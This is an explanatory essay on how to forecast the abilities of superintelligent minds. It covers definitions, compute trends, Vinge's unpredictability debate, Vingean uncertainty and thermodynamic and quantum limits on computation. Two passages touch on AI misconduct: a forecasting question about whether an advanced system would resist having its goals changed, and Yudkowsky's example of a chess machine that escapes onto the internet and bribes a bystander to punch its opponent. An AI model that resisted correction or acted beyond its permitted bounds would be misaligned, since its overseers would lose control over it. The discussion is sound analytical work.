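# How to forecast the properties of minds far beyond human intelligence

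## Stating what is to be forecast

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans, and large groups of human experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, but statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have reasoned since at least the 1960s about what such minds could and could not do, how they would be built and what they would want. This reasoning draws on physics, the theory of computation, the study of agents and measured trends in computing. Some of the results are close to theorems and some are guesswork, and popular writers often present both without distinguishing them.

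### What counts as a superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument relies on only one of the machine's abilities, skill at machine design, which Good's definition assumes it has.

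In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more exactly, as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with others. He left open what it is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

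In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. Pablo and Leo's encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

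The forms of superintelligence perform differently on simple tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when a job splits into parts, but the people doing them still have to communicate. How much it helps is disputed. In the comments under the guide, one reader reported from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and he blamed the way science is organised. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. He posted no data there, so the figure deserves little weight, but on either explanation a thousand times more minds need not produce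 a thousand times more results.

Bostrom uses "direct reach" to mean what a mind can do by itself, without first building something else. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he takes their indirect reach to be the same, since any one of them could eventually create the other two. The form therefore matters a great deal when forecasting the first year, and much less when forecasting the first thousand years.

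The comparison with whole groups of experts comes from a report by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In the report's example, tens of thousands of experts work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group has 20,000 experts and the superintelligence takes one year, it outperforms 200,000 person-years of skilled work.

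Fixing the tools people may use at those of 2010 keeps the bar from rising as tools improve. Otherwise, in the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered a higher bar, a system whose results would not improve if a large group of humans joined in, but decided against it. Under the bar they kept, AlphaGo (a Go-playing program) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) do not qualify, because each excels in only one domain. A collective of millions of copies of one program counts as a single system.

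A machine could therefore pass Bostrom's 1998 test and fail this one. A single program much cleverer than any human in every field might still do worse than twenty thousand specialists on a problem they can easily divide among themselves.

AI in December 2026 is below the DeepMind bar, and its abilities are very uneven. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026). The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models could do the research group Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of its employees. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the newest Claude as "almost" AGI, under a definition limited to intellectual tasks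 that people do with a computer.

### Why the plain question has no answer

Two people can give opposite answers to the question "What will a superintelligence be like?" and both be right, because they picture different minds, assume those minds have different resources, or mean different things by "will".

A forecast first needs to specify which kind of mind it is about. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum that ends in an idealised agent that no computer can run. Superintelligence covers the enormous range between their threshold for it and that endpoint. A statement that holds for a system just above the threshold may be false of one that has all the energy of a star to compute with.

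A mind's resources matter just as much. Whether a superintelligence could cure ageing within a year depends partly on whether it has laboratories or only a sealed server and a library. Even with laboratories, and even if it thought a million times faster than a human, it would have to wait for some results, such as how mice age. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments run in real time when nobody can simulate them precisely enough.

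Computation is the resource that forecasters measure most closely, and the usual quantity is effective compute: the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic, effective compute triples without a single new chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times:

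1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten years at that pace would bring ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. They also warn that errors in the factors compound. Some of the estimates they cite put algorithmic gains at 6 times a year instead of 3. That doubles the yearly product, so after ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand. "A superintelligence with the computers of 2036" is therefore a vague description unless it includes a number.

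A forecast should also state which property it is about. People who ask what a superintelligence will be like may mean its capability, its speed, its internal structure, its goals, or whether it has experiences. The definitions settle only capability, because they define superintelligence by it. Bostrom expressly left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, so neither follows from the word "superintelligence".

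Capability is not really a single quantity either. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibility that the skill involved does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A superintelligence in the DeepMind sense would plan weddings well, but its lead over people might still be vast at some tasks and slight at others. A forecast of "capability" in general would hide those differences.

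The last thing to specify is whether the forecaster is claiming that something is impossible, possible, likely or certain. These claims need quite different support.

| Kind of claim | What establishes it | What overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A law of nature or a theorem, with an argument that the task falls under it | A working example, or an error in applying the law |
| Possible | An existing example, or a design that known science permits | A law or theorem that rules the thing out |
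| Likely | Trends, incentives, the record of similar cases | Better evidence of the same sort |
| Certain | A law, theorem or definition that covers every mind of the stated kind | A single exception that known science permits |

Many weak forecasts begin with a sound claim that something is possible and then treat it as a prediction. Computers copy programs without loss, so a digital superintelligence could exist in many copies. Whether it *will* copy itself depends on what it wants and on who controls the machines, and evidence about copying has no bearing on either. Bostrom made a similar point about hardware in 1998, writing that studies of physical feasibility can show at most what will happen if people want it to happen, and not when it will happen.

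The opposite mistake, concluding that a task is impossible because nobody has managed it, is just as common. A long record of failure is some evidence that the task is hard for the people who tried it with the tools they had, but it does not show that the task is impossible.

### One vague question made into four

Specifying the mind, the resources, the property and the kind of claim breaks "what will a superintelligence be like?" into many smaller questions that someone could try to answer. Here are four.

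1. Is there a number of bits per second that no mind of any kind can erase while running on one gigawatt at room temperature? This concerns speed, and the claim at issue is one of impossibility.
2. Could a digital mind with a thousand times the effective compute of 2026 do in one year what twenty thousand experts with 2010 technology do in ten, on problems that need no new experiments? This concerns capability, and asks only for possibility.
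3. Would a system that meets the DeepMind bar, trained by methods like those of 2026 and connected to the internet, probably resist an attempt to change its goals? This concerns goals, and the answer is a likelihood.
4. Must every system that meets the bar, whatever its material and however much power it draws, have conscious experiences? This concerns experience, and "must" makes it a claim of certainty.

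The question about erasing bits has a numerical answer that a physics student can work out, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent the mind is. Settling the question about the twenty thousand experts requires describing a system and showing that known science allows it. The behaviour of existing models and general arguments about agents both bear on whether the system would resist a change of goals, but they will give only a probability with wide margins, and no calculation will settle the question. Without an accepted theory of consciousness, a forecaster has no grounds for saying that such systems must have experiences, but can still think it quite possible that some do.

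Someone can be confident about the bits and have no view about the goals without contradicting themselves. But if they insist on answering the original question with a single answer, they will have to sound equally sure of everything.

### Ceilings, floors and orders of magnitude

The results that narrow a forecast most are ceilings and floors. A ceiling is a level of performance that no mind can exceed, given stated laws or theorems. A floor is a level of performance shown to be reachable, either by an existing example or by a design that known science permits. The best possible mind's performance lies between the two.

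The gap between the floor and the ceiling is sometimes tiny. For signal speed, the ceiling is the speed of light in a vacuum, and ordinary optical fibre already reaches about two-thirds of it, which sets the floor. *Superintelligence 5* reports figures from Bostrom's book that imply digital components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons. A forecaster can therefore say with confidence that signals in artificial minds could travel some six orders of magnitude faster than in brains, and that almost no further gain is possible.

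For many practical questions, the limits that would bind any superintelligence are too high to settle much. Genewein and colleagues list such limits, from the speed of light to the theorems of logic, but concede that it is hard to tell from them whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

The same team describes how to reduce uncertainty by working down from the theoretical limit of intelligence or up from today's systems and trends. A floor is based on something that exists or that known science permits, so it is stronger than an extrapolated trend, which can stop next year.

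With gaps this large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, and a rough estimate is often good enough. In 1998, Bostrom gave two figures for the human brain's computing power. Counting neurons, connections and signals gave about 10^17 operations per second, while scaling up from the retina, whose work engineers had already imitated in robot vision, gave 10^14. He estimated that the fastest supercomputers would match the brain between 2004 and 2008 if the low figure was right, and between 2015 and 2024 if the high one was. The thousandfold difference moved the date by only eleven to sixteen years because computers were doubling in speed every twelve to eighteen months. With slower progress, it would have moved the date much further.

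### The order of the work

Vinge (2005), a mathematician and novelist, held that what follows the arrival of greater-than-human intellect is "intrinsically less knowable". A forecaster has to address this objection before any other, by deciding how much of the subject can still be forecast.

The forecaster next identifies ceilings, which hold for every mind and so require no guess about its design. They come from physics, mathematics and the theory of learning, which limits what any mind can infer from a given amount of data. The forecaster has to separate these limits from present-day obstacles that may not last. The forecaster then establishes floors from existing examples and from designs that known science permits. Goals and conduct follow, since what a mind would do depends partly on what it can do. Measured trends come after that, because a forecaster who extends a trend beyond the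 human range needs to know which ceilings could stop it. Finally, the forecaster grades each claim by its support and gives it a probability.

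## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Vinge's objection has a mild form and a strong one. The mild form is "less knowable", the wording of his 2005 talk, and a forecaster can accept it and still make predictions with wider margins of error. In the strong form, nobody can know anything about a greater mind, so forecasting is pointless.

### The wall and the goldfish

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first. They used to set their grandest inventions millions of years in the future, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" only a short way ahead.

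An article on LessWrong, a forum and wiki about reasoning and AI, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write a story about a being with greatly increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. Vinge went further in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995) for the magazine *Wired*, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Critics quoted the line back at him three years later.

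Vinge supported this claim with comparisons to animals. Natural selection tests changes in the real world, while humans can simulate them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals. Vinge didn't think speed was the only difference, since he doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The best-known comparison is with a goldfish. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) describes a 2008 interview in which Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

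The comparison supports a wall only if whatever stops the goldfish from understanding people would also stop people from understanding a superintelligence.

### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list.

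Bostrom replied that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that nobody knows, or could know, much about the world after superintelligence. He added that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition to superintelligence go well, because they could not tell what their actions would lead to. This consequence is awkward, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

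His better reply was to make some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought we could use economic reasoning to predict parts of their behaviour. He also thought much would follow from the values a superintelligence's makers gave it. The colonisation forecast could easily be wrong, since it assumes the superintelligence wants something that more space and matter would help with. But a critic who rejects it has to say which assumption fails, and that also requires reasoning about what a superintelligence would be like.

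Hanson attacked the analogy because he doubted that creatures form a single ladder of intelligence, with each one baffling to those well below it. In his view, a goldfish fails to understand humans mainly because it seems unable to think abstractly about anything, presumably including other goldfish. Linguists, logicians and computer scientists distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans are general systems, so how well they can grasp the general nature of another mind depends on how much they know about minds, which they can learn about from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

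Hanson allowed that the best account of some future mind might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or follow an explanation of them. He said his vision of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than stopping at a wall. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that physics and mathematics rule out some futures.

Even creatures with no understanding can predict something about greater minds. In the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney asked what insects get right about people. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom would have caught it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. These insects' built-in model of a human is crude but right about the few things that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might predict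 some aspects of far greater minds without coming close to understanding them.

His comparison is less comforting than it looks. Insects became fitted to their surroundings over many generations, as those with the wrong instincts died. People have no such history with superintelligences and will have to rely on reasoning instead.

In his answers, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, and he thought the mild one "still very credible". Over the previous five or ten years, he had also found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition, because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious work. He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine. He also said that if the change came slowly, speculating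 about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson thought their remaining disagreement was mainly about timing. Most thoughtful people accept that a billion years of progress could produce minds they can hardly imagine, but Vinge expected such minds within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

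Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, compared the coming change to the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Ten years later he told Orban that he was still more inclined than most people to think that nobody could predict what would follow it, but that this might not matter if humans themselves grew smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told Vinge in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand what was going on.

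So Vinge had only an analogy and an intuition to support the strong claim. A more rigorous argument for unpredictability supports a much narrower claim.

### What copying the moves would prove

LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* argues that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence, and no human is one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary player who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted.

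1. Suppose that in every position Anna can say exactly which move Deep Blue will make.
2. She sits down at a board of her own and plays the moves she predicts.
3. She then plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than Anna, so she cannot have this ability.

Yampolskiy (2019) gave a proof of this kind for superintelligence in *Unpredictability of AI*. He concluded that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals.

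The reasoning is sound for chess, but it shows only that Anna must mispredict some moves. She might predict nineteen moves in twenty, including every forced recapture, and still lose because of the others. Yampolskiy says that his result allows statistical predictions that beat chance.

The argument also assumes that Anna predicts quickly and without help. A reader commenting under the Arbital entry asked whether a person could not work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get its exact moves. In principle a person could, and the entry allows for this by limiting the principle to prediction without machine aid. In practice there is far too much to work through. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, without sleep, Anna would need more than six years to cover one second of its work, and over a thousand years for a move that took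 it three minutes. With a second copy of the program and a computer like Deep Blue's, she could get the answer in about the time Deep Blue took. (This assumes that the program always makes the same move in the same position.)

The argument also applies to gaps in ability between humans. An amateur can't foresee every move a grandmaster will make, because if she could, she would play as well as the grandmaster, but nobody thinks this makes grandmasters unknowable.

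Yampolskiy then concluded that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but the proof alone does not establish this. Anna can't predict a chess program's next move, but she can be certain it will be legal if the program generates only legal moves. It is much harder to know whether anyone could build comparable limits into a superintelligence acting in the world, and the proof does not show whether they could.

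### Hidden moves and a predictable result

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure what it will achieve. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up knowing its moves in advance to build a program that played better than they did. They still knew how it chose its moves, and that it would steer the game towards positions it rated as winning. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes more confident that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

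A thought experiment on LessWrong uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, to explain how someone can be surer of how a game will end than of the moves that lead there. At each turn, Anna writes down how likely she thinks each of Deep Blue's legal moves is. If there are twenty and she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each one 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to her probabilities.

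Anna now has the same expectations about the next move for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If she gave equal odds to twenty moves on each of forty turns, she would put her chance of guessing either player's whole sequence of moves at about one in 10^52, but she could still be almost certain who would win.

The difference is that she knows Deep Blue plays the move it rates most likely to win. If it plays a move she thought poor, she suspects that she has overlooked something. If RandomBlue plays the same move, she assumes the random draw produced a bad one. Someone who could trace every line of play to its end would not face this puzzle, because she would also know which moves Deep Blue would play.

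This kind of forecast is vague, but the result of a game can refute it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker opponent, Mr. G. He treats "Kasparov will win" as a prediction that the final position will belong to one enormous class of positions and not to another. He can make this prediction because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do.

### Where the result is hidden too

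How much a person can foresee depends on the setting as well as on the mind. In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. He also gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, so it would be wrong to predict that the more intelligent player will win.

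This holds only while the machine is confined to the game. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. It would then be acting in the real world, where nobody knows the perfect strategy.

Vingean uncertainty also depends on knowing the goal. Suppose someone reverses the scoring in a chess program so that it searches just as deeply but tries to lose. An opponent who did not know which version was running could predict neither the moves nor the winner. Some conclusions are still possible without knowing the goal. If people found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables carried power efficiently and that the machine's makers were highly intelligent, even if they did not know what the power was for.

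A greater mind is harder to predict in domains whose rules people don't know. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its home. The family would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the facts it relies on. They might reasonably predict that a far cleverer builder would find some way to cool the house, but they could not say how cold it would get or what else such a builder could do.

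A forecast that a superintelligence will achieve its goal assumes that the goal is achievable, and people can judge this only where they know the rules. Yampolskiy quotes examples from chemistry and human psychology. Chemists know enough to say that no mind will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. People understand human psychology much less well, and the weaknesses they have found in it so far often came as a surprise, so forecasters should be far less sure of what a superintelligence could persuade someone to do.

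An observer watching two equally strong chess programs play each other can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Predicting that a superintelligence will get what it wants therefore assumes that no mind of similar power is working against it.

### Whether any thought is beyond humans

Hanson's answer to the goldfish comparison relied on humans being general thinkers. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, took this idea further. A universal Turing machine can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to act as one, since they can follow a program's instructions on paper.

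Sullivan argued that a greater mind would differ from a human one as a newer processor differs from an older one, by being faster and holding more at once. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no sign of one above the human level. Even a mind that found our most advanced theorems obvious would be exploring the same space of truths as humans, only further along. He admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

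The physicist David Deutsch made a similar case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can use computers to make up for that.

The argument from Turing machines has a gap, because carrying out a calculation is not the same as understanding it. A clerk who worked through Deep Blue's program on paper would produce its moves without learning why they were good. Deutsch also needs the premise that the human ability to create explanations has no built-in limit.

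The philosopher Colin McGinn would deny that premise. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans are free of such limits. He argued that whatever property of the brain explains consciousness is closed to us.

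Deutsch's side can answer that rats and monkeys lack general language, so they reveal no more about human limits than the goldfish did. But a laptop is also a universal machine for practical purposes, and it will never prove a theorem if it only ever runs a chess program. A mind could likewise be universal, in that it could run any program, and still be closed to some ideas because of the program it is running. The disagreement depends on whether people can keep changing how they form concepts, through learning and culture, without ever meeting a limit. Nobody has settled this, and evidence would be hard to get, because people who failed to grasp an idea after many explanations could always blame the explanations.

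For forecasting, limits on time and memory matter more than whether a human could understand a greater mind in principle. On Deutsch's view, humans could understand an explanation that takes a thousand lifetimes to read, but no forecaster could use it. Groups can understand more than individuals. In the posts of Finney and colleagues, Sullivan observed that people already said no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and Hanson had argued that the limits of individuals do not limit humanity as a whole. Engineers divide an aircraft into parts that different people understand. It is unknown whether a superintelligence's thoughts could be divided in the same way.

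### Acts, outcomes, structure and experience

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "predict" for four different things.

| What is to be predicted | Main obstacle | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Predicting every act unaided would make the predictor as capable | Give odds, rule out some acts, or run a copy |
| Outcomes | Unknown goals, unknown rules or well-matched rivals | Predict success where the goal is known and achievable |
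| Structure | Possible cognitive closure, and sheer complexity | Work out general features |
| Experience | Possible cognitive closure, and no accepted theory of consciousness | Very little |

Physicists can also sometimes predict a system's broad outcome without being able to predict its details. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact later state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of such systems without the small-scale detail.

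The argument about copying moves does not apply to predicting a mind's structure. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched and scored positions, but this knowledge did not enable them to play like Deep Blue. They had the advantage of having designed it. Forecasters studying a mind that humans had not designed would have to start from more general facts, for example that it must store information and somehow choose between actions.

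Vinge's goldfish analogy is most apt for what greater minds experience. Bostrom conceded in 1998 that even someone who knew that future minds had filled the universe with as much pleasure as possible might have no idea what those pleasures felt like. But he did not think this would prevent useful predictions of how such minds think and behave. Similarly, nobody knows what echolocation feels like to a bat, but zoologists can explain how it works and predict how a bat will use it to hunt.

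## Finding the physical ceilings

No computer running on one gigawatt at room temperature can erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. This limit applies to silicon, neurons and machines nobody has thought of yet, because it follows from thermodynamics rather than from how computers are built. Physics also limits how fast any system can change state, how much information it can hold, and how quickly a signal can travel between its parts. Most of these limits are far above anything in existence, and each rules out less than people tend to think.

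### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that it takes to erase one bit:

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, Landauer's limit comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing a gigawatt by that gives the 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second.

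Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of motion always take different states to different states, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must survive somewhere. Passing it to another bit in the machine only moves the information. If it passes into the random motion of molecules instead, the machine gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Only logical operations that merge different inputs into one output have to dissipate this much energy. Flipping a bit doesn't have to, because it loses no information: a second flip restores the original value. The mathematician John von Neumann had mistakenly supposed that every logical operation dissipates this much, as the physicist Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A later part of this section covers computers that avoid merging inputs.

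The minimum energy needed to erase a bit also falls with temperature. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, puts it at 2.87 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, which is a hundredth of the minimum in a warm room. Whether a mind would therefore gain by waiting for the universe to cool is disputed. On Earth, refrigeration cancels this saving. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvins into a room at 300 kelvins, which brings the total energy to exactly what it would have been at room temperature. In October 2026, Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, described a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at −269°C, and the energy used for cooling considerably shrinks its claimed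 million-fold advantage over today's chips.

A few zeptojoules per erased bit add up to a lot of heat in a dense computer. Sandberg imagines a molecular computer with 10^12 bits in each cubic centimetre, switching 10^15 times a second. If every switch erased a bit using the minimum possible energy, each cubic centimetre would give off 2.8 megawatts and vaporise.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) generalises the limit on the heat released by erasing information, so that a machine could use another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, instead. The paper also explores whether gravity emerges from such bounds, so a forecaster should treat this generalisation as a conjecture for now.

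### How fast a system can change

The ceiling on speed comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/4E seconds to pass from one state to another that a measurement can tell apart from it with certainty (h is Planck's constant). It can therefore make at most

4E/h

such changes per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. Parallel hardware doesn't get round this. If a designer spreads the same energy over a thousand components, Lloyd points out, each one runs a thousand times slower and the total stays the same.

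The system must have this energy but doesn't have to use it up, so the theorem sets no minimum on energy consumption. The theorem limits only how fast the system can take steps, and a better algorithm can achieve far more with each step. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the theorem allows. They are still slow because very little energy goes into each flip.

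Popular writing more often cites an older limit. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty principle and concluded that matter of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, which is 1.36 × 10^50 for a kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics said such arguments misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Sandberg quotes Landauer as saying that anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin and pass it off over lunch as a fundamental limit, and "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." The Margolus–Levitin theorem is the better limit to use because it has been proved. It allows four times as many operations for the same mass.

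### How much fits, and how far signals get

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a ceiling on storage in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. In terms of mass this is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram multiplied by each metre of radius. Sandberg works out that a proton could hold no more than 44 bits. The rough reason is that quantum uncertainty blurs states that lie too close together, and states that nobody can distinguish cannot encode anything. Bekenstein reached the bound through the thermodynamics of black holes, which no experiment has tested directly, so of the four ceilings it has the least evidence behind it.

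The Bekenstein bound is the least useful ceiling in practice because it is so far above what matter could probably store. It allows about 10^42 bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, while Lloyd estimates that such a kilogram could store about 10^31.

A signal takes at least d/c seconds to travel a distance d, where c is the speed of light. This affects how closely the parts of an enormous mind can work together, but it does not stop anyone from building one.

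| Ceiling | Formula | Theory it rests on | What it does not forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase a bit | kT ln 2 | Thermodynamics | Computing without erasing; cheaper erasure in the cold |
| Changes of state per second | 4E/h | Quantum mechanics | Getting more from each step; reusing the energy |
| Bits in a region | 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | Quantum theory and black-hole thermodynamics | More bits in a larger region or with more energy |
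| Signal delay | d/c | Relativity | Large minds whose parts act on their own |

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd asked how good a computer weighing one kilogram and filling one litre could be. Its total energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. If all of that goes into computing, the computer performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He calculated its memory by counting the states available to light of the same energy confined to one litre, and got 2.1 × 10^31 bits. An ordinary laptop of the time did about 10^10 operations per second and stored about 10^10 bits.

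Nearly all the energy in a normal computer is in the mass of its atoms and does no computing. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to release that energy to compute with it, leaving only radiation at about 600 million kelvins. Lloyd says its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang, and that "packaging issues alone" make the limit unlikely to be reached.

Besides a container, the laptop would need a way to get rid of errors. Any computer makes them, and correcting one means erasing the wrong value. The laptop can throw out unwanted bits only as radiation from its surface, so it overheats unless it makes fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, an object the size of a milk carton would need 4 × 10^26 watts flowing through it, which is about the power output of the Sun. At that rate, energy equal to the laptop's entire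 mass-energy would pass through it every nanosecond or less. Lloyd takes this as a reason to run well below the top speed.

He also calculated that the kilogram, if squeezed into a black hole, would run at the same speed but hold only 4 × 10^16 bits, and would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Physicists don't have the theory of quantum gravity needed to tell whether a black hole can compute at all.

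A milder calculation in the same paper is more useful to a forecaster because it doesn't require the computer to explode. It assumes that the kilogram stays ordinary matter, with one bit on each of its 10^25 atomic nuclei, and that the bits interact through normal electrical forces. Each bit can then perform about 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 10^40 per second. This is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop and thirty above the real one. The design still has problems. For example, reading even a hundredth of its memory through a single channel of 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

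So "the physical limit of computing" for one kilogram of matter may mean 10^50 or 10^40 operations per second, depending on how much control over matter the speaker assumes. Both figures are correct as limits, but neither is a forecast.

### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to measure how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate present AI from those limits. They added up the room left in chips, energy and software.

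The estimate for chips starts from Landauer.

1. At room temperature the limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and gives out one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more along the way. The team rounds this to 10.
3. Dividing, they get a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
4. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13. The gap is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they count as 6.

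One estimate is that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI by a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which is rounded down to 5 in the estimate. Collecting everything the Sun emits would add another 9 orders of magnitude, for a total of 14.

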